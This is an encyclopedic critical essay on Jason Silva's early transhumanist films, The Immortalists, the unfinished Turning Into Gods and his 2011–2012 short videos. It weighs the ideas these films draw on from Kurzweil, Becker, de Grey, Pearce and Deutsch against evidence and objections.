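# Jason Silva's early futurist films, 2009 to 2012: The Immortalists, Turning Into Gods and the first short videos

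## Silva, Kurzweil and The Immortalists, 2009 to early 2010

Jason Silva is a Venezuelan-born American television presenter and filmmaker. Between about 2009 and 2012 he made short films arguing that people will use technology to redesign their bodies, defeat ageing and merge with their machines. His outlook was transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. He took most of his ideas from a handful of books, above all *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and tried to make them exciting for people who would not read a 652-page book on the subject. The first film, *The Immortalists*, is an eight-minute documentary about death. The best known, *Turning Into Gods*, advertised a feature film that Silva was still planning.

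Silva earned a degree in film and philosophy at the University of Miami, where he and Max Lugavere made *Textures of Selfhood*, an experimental film about hedonism and spirituality. The film brought them to the attention of Current TV, the cable network that Al Gore and Joel Hyatt founded, and Silva worked there as a presenter and producer from 2005 to 2011. On their late-night show, *Max & Jason: Still Up*, the pair introduced an hour of other people's short documentaries from around the world.

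### Kurzweil's law and his timetable

Kurzweil's early work included software that reads printed text in any typeface. His argument about the future starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that run on the old ones. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) applied the same reasoning to evolution as a whole. Evolution produced humans, humans produced technology, and humans now use technology to produce more technology, with each stage faster than the one before.

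Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves for ever. A given method improves slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, following an S-shaped curve. He argues that when one method levels off, pressure grows to find another, which then continues the improvement. When vacuum tubes stopped getting faster and cheaper, transistors took over. Over a long enough period, the separate curves look like one line. Kurzweil (2001) suggested in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people fail to foresee this progress because earlier generations expected the future to resemble their present, which had resembled their past.

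*The Singularity Is Near* turns this into a programme based on three technologies. Genetics will let doctors reverse ageing and cure cancer and heart disease. Nanotechnology, the building of tools molecule by molecule, will put tiny robots in the bloodstream to fight infections, replace organs and extend the brain. Kurzweil considers artificial intelligence at or above the human level the most important of the three, and compares its arrival with the development of biology. He expects computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for a person, by 2029. He predicts the technological singularity for 2045, when technology, above all machine intelligence, will improve so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond that point. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

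A film about death also has to assume that the law applies to living bodies as well as computer chips, and Silva firmly believed that it does. "Biology is becoming an information technology", he said in Know Your Meme's *Q&A with Futurist Jason Silva* (2012). The neuroscientist David J. Linden thinks Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with understanding biology. Machines read genomes faster and more cheaply every year, but scientists' understanding of genetics has grown slowly. Stopping a body from ageing requires that understanding, and rapidly falling sequencing costs do not provide it.

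### Becker's diagnosis and Harrington's cure

Silva got a timetable from Kurzweil and a reason to care about it from the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker, whose book *The Denial of Death* (1973) won a Pulitzer Prize two months after he died. Becker argued that humans know they will die, find the knowledge close to unbearable, and build much of their culture as a defence against it. Fight Aging!'s *The Goal-Oriented Immortalist* (2009) quotes an interview with the transhumanist magazine *h+* in which Silva said that no other thinker he had come across summed up the human condition as well as Becker.

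Silva (2009) set out his own version in *Immortalism*, an article dated 4 September 2009. Following Becker, he describes three ways people stay sane. Believers look to a God who can grant eternal life, but Silva answers that God never came and that science has made the belief all but obsolete. Lovers turn each other into gods and feel outside time for a while, until they see that the beloved's body will decay like any other. Artists try to leave behind a work that will outlast them, which Silva finds touching even though the artist still dies.

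Silva looked for a solution in *The Immortalist* (1969) by the American novelist Alan Harrington, who wanted society to stop consoling itself, spend the money and "hunt down death like an outlaw". Silva took from Harrington the name immortalism for the view that death is a problem for engineers to solve. Harrington wanted to eliminate death as the inevitable result of ageing, but not deaths from other causes, such as car crashes and murders. He did not consider this arrogant, since nobody had denounced doctors as pretentious for bringing smallpox and polio under control.

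The comparison makes the job look easier than it is. Smallpox and polio are caused by viruses, which a vaccine can prepare the body to fight, but nobody has found a comparable single cause of ageing. Harrington also pointed to spaceflight, asking why death should be beyond conquest when humans had gone beyond the moon and landed craft on Mars. Success at one hard task is poor evidence about another, and it does not even guarantee more success at the same one. Kurzweil's critics point out that anyone who extended the trend of the 1960s from the 1969 moon landing would have expected large lunar bases and crewed missions to distant planets, but exploration stalled.

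Silva rejects the acceptance of death, quoting Harrington's view that philosophies which teach it are a waste of time. He thinks people who call death a good thing are rationalising to keep its horror out of mind. Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longevity research, welcomed the article for tactical reasons. Its blogger compared Silva's position to a flag planted far out in the field, which would make more modest proposals look moderate.

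### The "art direction" essay

In "Why Science Needs to Bring Sexy Back", an essay for the *Huffington Post*, Silva asked why so few people seemed interested. He complained that not many people at cocktail parties knew about bioprinting, the growing of organs or "the coming technological singularity". He and a friend decided that the problem was a "lack of art direction". Silva argued that scientists were failing to make people feel awe, and that facts without feeling would not win over a mass audience.

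Most of Silva's examples came from space travel. He cited a *Newsweek* article in which Jeremy McCarter picked up the astronaut Buzz Aldrin's suggestion that NASA send an artist into space and added that the programme could use some star power. Silva thought synthetic biology, genetic engineering and stem-cell research could use it too. He envied the late eighteenth century described in Richard Holmes's *The Age of Wonder*, when scientists wrote poetry and poets knew some science. He named SpaceCollective, a website by Rene Daalder and Folkert Gorter that combined speculation about the future with careful design, as a current model. He also borrowed the slogan "To agitate the sleep of mankind" from his friend's production company.

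The essay probably dates from December 2009. Silva discusses Aldrin's memoir *Magnificent Desolation*, which came out that year, and still introduces himself as a host at Current TV. By February 2010 he was making the same case to the blogger Maria Popova. In *Brain-picking CurrentTV’s Max Lugavere & Jason Silva*, he said that science sometimes lacks a good narrative and needs better storytelling, design and framing.

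This is a thin diagnosis of public indifference, since it rests on Silva's impressions of his own circle. He does not consider that some of those guests had heard of the singularity and doubted it. His list also puts bioprinting, which laboratories were already working on, beside a forecast for 2045, as if both were scientific news that the public had missed. Better art direction would make the two equally thrilling and leave viewers unable to tell which had happened. The essay is, however, an exact statement of what Silva meant to do in his films.

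### The film and its date

*The Immortalists* applies this approach to death. Nikola Danaylov (2010) outlines the film's argument in a post, also titled *The Immortalists*, on his website Singularity Weblog. Silva begins with death as a problem and finds that no religion or philosophy has given him an answer he can accept. So he goes to scientists and futurists he calls the immortalists, including Kurzweil and the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. They tell him that advances in technology can solve the problem and eventually will. An interviewer for Matador Network, who found the argument compelling, summed up Silva's position as the belief that death is an evolutionary flaw for humans to overcome.

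The outline closely matches that of the *Immortalism* article, and the argument is weak in the same place. Even if every religion and philosophy has failed to console Silva, it doesn't follow that medicine can give him what he wants. The case for the last step depends entirely on the experts, and Silva chose people who already believed in it. They also combine the claim that technology can end ageing with the forecast that it will. The first is about what biology permits, and could be true even if nobody manages it for a thousand years. Viewers who hope to benefit need the forecast to come true within decades.

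Sources disagree about when the film appeared. Know Your Meme gives 2010, and Danaylov posted it on 13 May of that year, just after the teaser for *Turning Into Gods*. But in September 2009 Fight Aging! described Silva as the director of the short film *The Immortalists*, so he had made it by then, and 2010 is more likely the year it found a wider audience online.

Silva's film may be older still. Fight Aging!'s *The Will to Immortality* (2007) describes a short film with the same title, then new on YouTube, with interviews of Kurzweil, Michael West, Michael Fossel and Dan Baker. The post does not name the filmmaker or list de Grey among the interviewees. The film could be an early cut of Silva's or somebody else's work, so the safest claim is still that his existed by September 2009. The feature documentary *The Immortalists*, about de Grey and the researcher Bill Andrews, is a separate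 film that Silva did not make. David Alvarado and Jason Sussberg discussed it with Danaylov (2014) in *David Alvarado and Jason Sussberg on Making “The Immortalists”*.

### Longevity escape velocity

De Grey's presence matters because he had an answer to the question of timing. He argued that life extension doesn't require a single cure for ageing. Critics tend to imagine such a cure and correctly observe that nobody is close to one. In his account, a first treatment only has to keep people alive until researchers have a second, and the second until they have a third. Once treatments arrive fast enough, people stop getting closer to death as they get older. This threshold is usually called longevity escape velocity. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, called it "actuarial escape velocity" and quantified it.

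The number comes from the chance of dying within a year. Across the ages at which most people die, that chance rises by about 10 per cent with every birthday. Medical progress pushes the other way, because the risk at any given age tends to fall over time. If *r* is the yearly fall, then:

risk next year = risk this year × 1.10 × (1 − *r*)

Without any medical progress, a 70-year-old with a 2 per cent chance of dying within the year would face a risk of about 5.2 per cent at 80. If death rates fell by 2 per cent a year, the fastest pace that the economists in de Grey's review had discussed, the risk at 80 would be about 4.2 per cent. If they fell by 10 per cent a year, it would be about 1.8 per cent, slightly lower than at 70. The risk stays level with age when death rates fall by about 9 per cent a year, a figure de Grey puts at roughly 10 per cent. He compares ageing to falling off a cliff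 with a jet pack, where a weak jet delays the landing and a strong enough one carries the jumper upwards.

De Grey's route to that speed starts with a treatment that adds 30 per cent to healthy life. Its first users would gain about 20 years, in which scientists could develop a treatment worth another 30 per cent, and so on. He wanted these treatments to repair damage as well as slow it, and he sorted the damage into seven categories of molecular and cellular side effects of metabolism. He concluded that if death rates at all ages fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150, because people who get the treatments a little too late are already frail.

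The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the rate of progress. Ten years at de Grey's pace would cut the death rate at every age by about two thirds, and progress would then have to continue without a long pause. Reaching the threshold would not abolish death. Someone whose yearly risk of dying stays at 2 per cent can expect to live about 50 more years on average. An average of 1,000 more years would require a yearly risk of one in a thousand, including accidents. Kurzweil's law, if it held for medicine, would be a reason to expect that kind of sustained progress. Linden's objection applies here, because repairing seven kinds of damage requires biological understanding, which he says has been growing slowly.

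### One more denial of death?

Silva accepted Becker's view that people believe in religion, romance and art because they cannot bear to die, but he did not apply it to his own belief in the singularity. It arguably applies there too, and Silva comes close to saying so himself. He told *h+* that "the desire to transcend this anxiety with technology, rather than art or religion" had led him to biotechnology and nanotechnology. Kurzweil is just as open in the documentary *Transcendent Man*. Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil* describes a scene in which he broods on the loneliness of dying, says he cannot bear it, and adds, "So I go back to thinking about how I'm not going to die."

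*Immortalism* replies that the older defences are symbolic, whereas Harrington proposed to engineer salvation in the real world. This is partly right, since a frightened person can still be correct, and fear of a disease is a good motive for curing it. But the older defences are not all symbolic. Someone who believes in heaven expects to actually survive death, and the psychologists who developed Becker's ideas into terror management theory count promises of literal immortality among the most obvious defences against the fear of death. Only a treatment that works would distinguish immortalism from those promises. In 2009 Silva had a forecast of such a treatment, which could comfort people whether or not it came true.

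*Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* (2025), an essay on the hopes that surround new medical technology, explains how people who accept that they are still mortal console themselves by expecting the advances they need to arrive within their lifetimes. Some try to improve their chances, as Kurzweil does by taking large numbers of pills to stay alive for the next advance. The essay uses Steve Jobs as an example of someone for whom the advances came too late. If the fear of death distorts the immortalists' judgement, it should show in the dates they predict. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, which is late but not hopeless for a man who looks after himself.

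Silva uses Becker to dismiss the case for accepting death as a product of anxiety, but an opponent can dismiss immortalism in the same way. Neither dismissal addresses whether a much longer life would be good. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel addressed that question in 2014, when he argued that physical and mental decline makes the years after 75 a burden on people and their families. A believer in rejuvenation can reply that repaired bodies would not decline, which answers Emanuel's argument without speculating about his motives.

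Silva never quite gave up the artist's defence either. He told Popova that he filmed moments of insight "as a way to immortalize them", which is Becker's creative device almost word for word. All this is a good reason to discount the immortalists' confidence, especially in their dates, but it is no reason to think that ageing can't be treated, which is a question for biologists.

### Where ageing research stands

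De Grey proposed his own test in 2004. Researchers would take mice from a long-lived strain, begin treating them two thirds of the way through their normal lifespan, and triple the time they had left. He thought this was highly likely within ten years if the field received perhaps $100 million a year. No laboratory had reported such mice by 2014. His defenders can argue that the field never received the money, and he did warn that his timing could be far off.

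Biologists have still made progress since the film. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025), an essay that answers Emanuel and argues for longer lives, describes rapid growth in research over the previous decade and several ways of extending life in animals. Silencing a single gene in the insulin-signalling pathway can nearly double a worm's lifespan, a result that launched the field. Researchers can also clear senescent cells, which have stopped working normally and send inflammatory signals to neighbouring cells. Epigenetic reprogramming, which draws on the technology behind cloning, has lengthened the remaining lives of old animals.

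These results are evidence against a fixed lifespan, and to that extent they support Silva's interviewees. They do not show that any treatment slows ageing in people. A worm lives for a few weeks, and de Grey argued that longer-lived species would gain proportionally less from drugs that imitate a restricted diet, the approach that David Sinclair and several other prominent gerontologists were pursuing in 2004. To meet de Grey's threshold, human death rates would have to fall by about a tenth every year. He expected effective rejuvenation therapies for humans to take at least 25 years, and possibly 100, which puts them no earlier than 2029.

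## Turning Into Gods, the documentary begun in 2010

Silva wanted his next film, *Turning Into Gods*, to cover much more than ageing. By 2 May 2010 he had put a concept teaser for it on Vimeo. Concept teasers are short videos that advertise the idea for an unmade film to attract viewers, partners and money. Danaylov, who posts under the name Socrates, credits the editing to Silva and Sean Puglisi.

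No transcript of the teaser is known, so the best evidence of its content comes from people who shared it. Riley (2011), in *Techno-optimism For All*, highlighted cures for death and the design of human brains, and called the mixture "Silva-style mysticism". The earliest dated account is *Jason Silva in The Imagination Age "Intentions: 128"* (2010), a blog post about Loveland, a Detroit project in which supporters owned land by the square inch. Silva had sent the teaser to the blogger, who gave the film its own inch and asked readers to help the project grow by watching and commenting.

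The blogger quotes a line in which Silva says that imagination lets people "think beyond our limitations to conceive of what might be" and go further than they thought possible. Imagining immortality is no evidence that it is achievable. Most inventions start with somebody imagining them, but people also imagine things that nobody will ever build. The blogger likes the film's ambition but wonders whether people will ever be safe from accidents, even after the singularity.

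### The synopsis and its borrowed lines

*Are Humans Turning Into Gods?*, a synopsis Silva wrote for the technology site Gizmodo, sets out the argument at more length. He wrote it largely in phrases borrowed from other people, several of whom meant something different. It opens with a line he attributes to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, "First we build the tools, then they build us". A close version comes from John Culkin, who was explaining McLuhan's ideas to teachers in 1967. McLuhan argued that media change how people perceive and live, often without their noticing. Silva takes the line literally, as a forecast that tools will rebuild human bodies.

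He then calls humanity "the ascending arrow of the great biological synthesis", a phrase from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Teilhard believed that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that it will end when human minds converge in union with God. Silva keeps the upward direction but puts humans in God's place at the end. Most biologists reject the idea that evolution has such a direction. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces best in current conditions, and many parasites have evolved to become simpler. Silva's argument hardly depends on the direction, because he expects people to design the next stage of evolution themselves, and they can learn little from its past course about where to go.

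Silva also pictures humanity on a tightrope between the ape and Friedrich Nietzsche's Overman. The image comes from *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, where man is a rope stretched over an abyss between animal and Overman. Nietzsche's Overman creates new values after belief in God collapses, and can affirm all of life, including its pain. Nietzsche was not describing an upgraded body, and it is hard to see how biotechnology could bring about the change he wanted, since a person could live for 500 years in perfect health and still hold entirely conventional values.

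The synopsis ends with Stewart Brand's line "We are as gods, and we might as well get good at it." Brand opened the *Whole Earth Catalog* with a version of it in 1968. The catalog was a guide to tools and books for people who wanted to educate themselves and shape their surroundings without relying on governments or big companies. Brand meant that humans already had godlike powers and used them badly. Silva's title places godhood in the future, and his synopsis has plenty about acquiring power but almost nothing about learning to use it well. He has since moved closer to Brand's view, and his website now offers a talk called "The Power of Gods" about whether human maturity can keep pace with innovation.

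One prediction in the synopsis was already out of date. Silva calls collaboration between biologists, electrical engineers and designers "hitherto inconceivable" and says people will soon take it for granted, but engineers and biologists had worked together for years in synthetic biology, a field he had promoted in his *Huffington Post* essay.

### Paradise engineering

In his synopsis, Silva says people will become "Paradise Engineers" through biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. The term comes from paradise engineering, the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to rewrite human biology so that lasting well-being replaces suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) claims that pain, anxiety and discontent evolved because they helped genes to spread. Feedback mechanisms in the brain also pull mood back towards a set level, which is why the happiness of lottery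 winners and newly-weds so often fades. Pearce concludes that better circumstances can't make people lastingly happy unless the set level is also raised.

Pearce expected long-acting drugs to do this first, followed by gene therapy and the genetic design of children. His early evidence comes from tuberculosis patients in the 1950s who began to feel exceptionally happy after a few weeks on a drug called iproniazid. Most had not been depressed before, and they did not need increasing doses to keep the effect. This is decent evidence that chemistry can lift an ordinary mood, but much weaker evidence that it can produce lifelong bliss. Pearce says that most antidepressants only modestly outperform a placebo in good trials.

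Pearce answers the objection that pain is useful by arguing that different degrees of pleasure could guide people instead. A burn would feel less wonderful than a warm bath, but it would not hurt. People would still need the difference, because someone who felt equally blissful in a bath and in a fire would not live long. The current abstract of BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative* calls these differences "information-sensitive gradients of well-being" and extends the project to all sentient life, including wild animals.

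In an interview with the art historian Homa Taj for MuseumViews, around mid-2010, Silva quoted Pearce as proclaiming that "genetically pre-programmed bliss" would become as natural as breathing, and asked what could be wrong with that. The closest wording in the 1995 manifesto describes a life of constant ecstasy about nothing in particular, a possibility that Pearce mentions and sets aside. Silva did not make up the view, however, because elsewhere on the BLTC Research site Pearce says of his own proposal that he hopes to make peak experiences as natural as breathing. But Silva leaves out the gradients, which are Pearce's answer to his question. Silva also says he is all for "stretching out perfect moments forever", which is closer to the image of a laboratory rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own pleasure centres. Pearce complains that people mistake that image for his whole project.

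Silva also leaves out the timescale. Pearce allowed about a thousand years for the end of suffering, whereas Silva talks as if the change were coming soon. The science since 1995 favours the slower estimate, if either. HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, a successor manifesto on Pearce's website, concedes that the genetics of suffering is vastly more complex than anyone imagined in 1995. Twin studies suggest that inherited differences account for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in how happy people are, but thousands of genetic variants each contribute a little, so engineers have no single gene to change. Almost every country that regulates heritable editing of the human genome prohibits it.

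Pearce and Nietzsche are an odd pair to combine in one synopsis. In *Zarathustra*, Nietzsche contrasts the Overman with the "last man", a figure he despised, who claims to have invented happiness and takes a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams. Silva ended his answer on Pearce with a line from the documentary *Flight From Death* about making a life that people would willingly live again and again. This closely resembles a test that Nietzsche proposed, but Nietzsche asked whether people could want the same life again with all its pain, while Silva wants to remove the pain first.

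### Mindfiles and the end of entropy

Silva also told Taj that the "Singularity means victory over entropy, decay and death". He expected scientists to reverse-engineer the human brain and create an artificial consciousness, and people to keep backup copies of their minds, or "mindfiles". He also expected humans to end natural selection.

The part about entropy is wrong if taken literally. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and in a closed system the total never falls. Bodies and refrigerators create order locally by using energy and giving off heat. Better medicine might keep a body in repair in the same way for a very long time, which is all that defeating ageing requires. It would still use energy, and no technology can stop the universe's usable supply from running down.

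If backups worked, they would address the Loveland blogger's worry about accidents. But it is unclear whether the copy would be the same person or somebody new with the same memories. Silva hardly discusses this, though he did tell Know Your Meme that once a machine responds to people subtly enough, "we'll simply accept that it is conscious". That acceptance might satisfy the dead person's friends, but it would not reassure somebody who is afraid of dying, because it does not settle whether the person has survived.

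Engineers have since built very capable machine intelligence by training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of data instead of reverse-engineering a brain, so today's systems do not provide a way to copy anybody's mind. Nobody has settled whether these systems are conscious. The 2026 manifesto at HedWeb treats how a brain produces a single unified experience as an unsolved problem, and people would probably need a solution before they could trust a backup of a mind.

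### Objections and replies

Taj was an enthusiastic recent convert to the subject, but pressed Silva on who would decide what counts as pleasure. Some people enjoy physical pain, and some religious believers value suffering because they think it redeems them. Silva replied that the promise of a heavenly reward exists to console people with hard lives, and that as poverty and disease recede, people will find more obscure forms of suffering unacceptable too. In this reply he predicted that everyone will eventually agree, but did not say who decides until then or what happens to people who never agree.

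Pearce's proposal is a better reply. Raising a person's usual mood need not change what that person enjoys, so a masochist and a monk could both feel better and keep their tastes. Adults could also choose for themselves, but parents would be choosing for their children. Pearce thinks a future society may consider it cruel to deliberately re-create today's ordinary states of mind, and may outlaw it. Taj's question would then apply to whoever wrote that law.

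Silva made the problem harder when Taj asked about the variety of human emotions. He called emotions "still just information" and said people would redraw them to suit their tastes. But tastes depend heavily on emotions. Someone who can rewrite what they want needs some other basis for deciding what to want, and Silva does not offer one.

Silva argued better about nature. Taj disliked technologies meant to dominate it and hoped for progress in tune with it. Silva answered that cancer is natural too and that this is no reason to respect it. He is right, and his reply refutes the idea that interfering with nature is wrong in itself, but it doesn't address ecological damage. On that, he said people may interfere as long as they don't destroy the environment, and that he thinks humanity will find ways to evolve without doing so, though he gave no reason to expect this.

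Taj's greatest fear was that extremist religious groups, some of them rich and popular, would use the technology for their own ends. Silva replied as if the question had been about religious resistance. He said that people always fear change, but that it will come in millions of tiny steps, with benefits so profound that "even the bio-luddites will be seduced". Bio-luddites are people who oppose biological enhancement, named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Silva's answer makes Taj's fear more serious. If nobody can resist the technology, extremists will want it too, and if it arrives in steps too small to alarm anyone, there may be no obvious moment to stop them.

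Silva repeated the reassurance to Weissmueller in October 2011, in an interview for the libertarian magazine *Reason* titled *How Drugs Helped Invent the Internet & The Singularity*. He said people have always been scared of new technologies but eventually assimilate them and live better. Anaesthetics fit this pattern well, but leaded petrol poisoned people for decades after they had assimilated it. Past successes don't show that the next invention will be safe, especially when it alters the people who have to judge it.

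Other doubts came from people who helped to publicise the film. The Gizmodo editor who introduced Silva's synopsis, signing as JD, called him quite optimistic and added "I'm not so sure", without giving a reason. Christianity Today's news notice *Turning into Gods?* (2011) pointed readers to a cover story on whether people who believe in eternal life should care about such possibilities at all. Belief in heaven removes much of the urgency from Silva's case, which draws on the fear that death is the end. It doesn't make a longer life worthless, and Christians go to the doctor like everyone else. In *8 Questions with Jason Silva*, Guess asked about an afterlife, and Silva said he wished he had some certainty but for now had only "terror of death". A reader without that terror can treat life extension as ordinary medicine and wait to see whether it works.

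### What became of the film

Silva was confident in 2010 that he could get the feature made. He had recently signed with Creative Artists Agency, a large Hollywood talent agency. Taj asked how he would sell the project to a studio when there were few precedents beyond *Transcendent Man*, Barry Ptolemy's documentary about Kurzweil, which only a handful of people had seen at festivals. Silva said that Ptolemy was a good friend and would probably collaborate, and that a viral campaign might find the audience online. He was encouraged by how many sites had already shared the teaser.

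In his synopsis, Silva promised interviews with "the world's most interesting minds" but named none of them. He did record a conversation with Ptolemy, which the culture blog Dangerous Minds posted with the teaser. It is unclear who, if anyone, was funding the feature. Accounts from December 2011 mention an unnamed Oscar-nominated producer, and no budget or distributor is known.

In March 2012 Know Your Meme still expected the film to be released that year. After Silva appeared at the TEDGlobal conference in June, he told Guess the film was "on pause" because National Geographic had hired him to present a television series about the brain. He also said he wanted to keep making short videos, which he considered the most effective way to reach many people. In an interview that September he listed his upcoming work and did not include the film.

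There is no sign that Silva ever finished or released the film. In October 2026 his website listed his television series, online videos, books and talks, but not *Turning Into Gods*. The teaser appears to be the main part of the project that reached the public. Silva paused the project in 2012 because of his job at National Geographic, but he has not publicly explained why he never resumed it. One likely reason is that the short videos already did what he wanted the feature to do, and he could make them without booking interviewees or persuading a studio.

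Two later works have similar titles. Silva gave the talk "We Are the Gods Now" at the Sydney Opera House for the Festival of Dangerous Ideas. Costello (2012) previewed it that September in *Concrete Playground meets techno-philosopher Jason Silva*. *We Are As Gods* (2021) is a documentary about Stewart Brand by Alvarado and Sussberg, who also made the other film called *The Immortalists*.

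## The short films of 2011 and 2012

Silva began making short videos in 2011, while he was still planning the feature. Each presents one idea in a few minutes, with Silva talking fast over music and rapidly changing images. In *How can philosophy play a larger role in media experiences?* (2011), he traced the videos to his first reading of Kurzweil, whose ideas he thought deserved better than their usual "dry, academic packaging". He called his alternative "shots of philosophical espresso". He gave Costello the more practical reason that blogs were full of intelligent discussion, but hardly anybody was making short, engaging videos on the same subjects.

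Silva made the early short films with Marija Coneva, a media artist who led a team called NotThisBody. In an essay for Big Think, he quotes her as saying that the work puts existing material in a new context, so that viewers notice patterns they would miss by staring at each piece separately. The pair's films include *You Are a RCVR*, *The Beginning of Infinity*, *Imagination* and *Abundance*. In December 2011, the investor Brad Feld shared another, *To Understand Is to Perceive Patterns*, in *Ecstatic Metapattern Rants*.

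Silva adopted the label "performance philosophy" for these videos, meaning presenting ideas as a show, with voice, image and music. His models were the psychologist Timothy Leary and the designer Buckminster Fuller. Leary used to say that Aristotle would have a talk show if he were alive. In Silva's version, Aristotle would travel the world and post phone videos on YouTube. Aristotle left dense lecture notes, which people still study partly because they can stop at any line and check the argument.

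### Speech first, pictures later

Silva improvised the words on camera because he wanted to record his excitement as it happened. He told Know Your Meme that he added the images to put viewers inside his head and hoped the films would work as "micro-psychedelic experiences". HD Pro Guide reported that for *Radical Openness* he searched Shutterstock's stock footage by keyword to illustrate everything he had said. The credits in *RADICAL OPENNESS for TEDGlobal by @Jason_Silva* (2012) also name the composer Bix Sigurdsson and the Imaginary Foundation, a design label that supplied still images.

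Pictures chosen this way can make a sentence clearer or more exciting, but they are not evidence for it, because someone who searches for footage of networks will find some whatever the speaker claims about them.

Silva wanted the editing to reveal patterns that recur at different scales. In HuffPost's *The Beginning of Infinity*, he explains that he and his collaborators did this by using time lapse and cutting between very small and very large things, "from the nano to the galactic". He learned from the author Sebastien Marincolo's comments on *Koyaanisqatsi* (1982) that compressing time reveals patterns people otherwise miss. In that film, which has no narration, Godfrey Reggio speeds up city traffic until the cars seem to dance to a mechanical rhythm.

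Time lapse works here because traffic lights actually coordinate the cars. Cutting between things that look alike is riskier. In *To Understand Is to Perceive Patterns*, Silva says that "man-made systems are looking exactly like natural systems". The film's description, which *To Understand is to perceive patterns* (2012) reproduces, compares the threads of a fungus with the internet, the brain's neurons and a computer model of dark matter. All look like tangled filaments. But gravity pulls dark matter into that shape, while a fungus grows in search of food, so studying fungi would teach an astronomer little about galaxies.

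Some resemblances do reflect a shared problem. Slime moulds and railways both have to link many places efficiently and keep working when a link breaks. Tero and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, laid out food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo, and a slime mould connected it with a network about as efficient as the region's railways. The description also quotes the physicist Albert-László Barabási, who wrote that many real networks "converge to similar architectures". His best-known example is the scale-free network, in which a few points have an enormous number of connections. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 networks and found the strongest level of evidence for that pattern in only 4 per cent.

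Some critics complained that Silva explains too much, like a voice-over narrator. He replied in an April 2012 interview with Ross Andersen for *The Atlantic* that feeling an experience is not enough, and that somebody has to narrate it in real time. Reggio's film is a counterexample, since viewers see its patterns without help. But Silva's subjects are more abstract, and few people would work out a theory of ideas from pictures of fungi and galaxies. The speed of the narration is a bigger problem than the amount, because it leaves viewers no time to think of an objection.

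Silva sometimes told viewers how to interpret a video. Dangerous Minds' *Musings on Terence McKenna's Emergence of Language* quotes him presenting one "not as an empirical scientific presentation" but as an imaginative response to a wild hypothesis, McKenna's idea that psychedelic mushrooms helped early humans develop language. He made a much stronger claim for the singularity, telling Know Your Meme that it was a beautiful metaphor "anchored in real data explorations".

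### *The Beginning of Infinity* and David Deutsch's book

Silva and notthisbody presented *The Beginning of Infinity* on Big Think shortly before the Singularity Summit of 15 October 2011. Silva says the film was inspired "in part" by the book of the same name by David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing. His HuffPost text mentions the book once, at the start, and then discusses fungi, social networks and the benefits of telescopes and marijuana.

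Deutsch argues that people make progress by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and that with the right knowledge they can achieve anything the laws of physics allow. His title means that they will always be near the beginning, because there is always more to learn. He says that problems are inevitable, since each solution creates new ones that nobody can fully foresee, but also that problems are soluble. Silva usually keeps only the idea that problems are soluble. He expects technology to end ageing, scarcity of attention and even entropy, and says little about what might go wrong next.

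The book also distinguishes prediction from prophecy. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they have a good explanation of how the moon moves. Prophets claim to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has created yet. Deutsch points out that people in 1900 had not conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they could not have judged either unlikely. Extending a trend in technology has the same problem, since the trend lasts only as long as people keep making discoveries.

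This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's date of 2045. Kurzweil replies that many unpredictable events can add up to something predictable. Nobody can follow one molecule in a gas, but physicists can calculate the pressure. The comparison works fairly well for the price of computing, which has fallen steadily for decades. It works less well for what people will do with the computers, and predictions of immortality depend on that.

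Deutsch also rejects the idea that machines will have a superior kind of mind. He thinks humans can already understand anything that can be understood, so an artificial mind could only think faster and remember more, and people could use the same technology to keep up. But he shares more of Silva's hopes than his warnings suggest. Near the end of the book he expects medicine to cure old age within a few lifetimes, and people to back up their brains in case of accidents. The prediction about old age looks a lot like a prophecy. He could defend the claim that no law of physics forbids a cure, but by his own argument he can't know when one will arrive.

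Deutsch's book also conflicts with the film's method. Silva writes that people who see patterns recur across scales glimpse "a visceral understanding of the infinite", but Deutsch denies that knowledge comes from noticing repetition. On his account, a viewer who sees that a city resembles an ant colony has found something to explain but has not yet explained it.

Silva and Deutsch both describe the universe as waking up. Silva told Museum Views in 2010 that the singularity is this awakening. Deutsch used the same image in a later TED talk (transcribed on Amara as *After billions of years of monotony, the universe is waking up*) to describe the human ability to create new things. In the talk, he says that pessimistic accounts of humanity contain some truth but are misleading "as prophecies". In his book, he judges optimistic accounts by the same standard.

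### *Radical Openness* and the spread of ideas

Silva made *Radical Openness* for the June 2012 TEDGlobal conference, whose theme was also "Radical Openness". He described the film as an ode to the power of ideas, which "leap from brain to brain like organisms". The comparison comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a piece of culture that copies itself as genes do. Open Culture's *Jason Silva Preaches the Gospel of Radical Openness in Espresso-Fueled Video* (2012) lists Dawkins among the film's inspirations, along with Kurzweil and the science writers Matt Ridley, Steven Johnson and Kevin Kelly.

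If ideas spread like organisms, the ones that spread best need not be true or useful. Dawkins's examples of successful memes included blind faith, which persists by discouraging questions. Deutsch devotes a chapter of his book to the difference between ideas that spread because they survive criticism and ideas that spread because they disable it. Silva wanted to package philosophy in the most "infectiously shareable" forms, which would help either kind spread. One reader at Open Culture made a similar complaint, describing radical openness as the belief that "you don't need to test your ideas" against reality.

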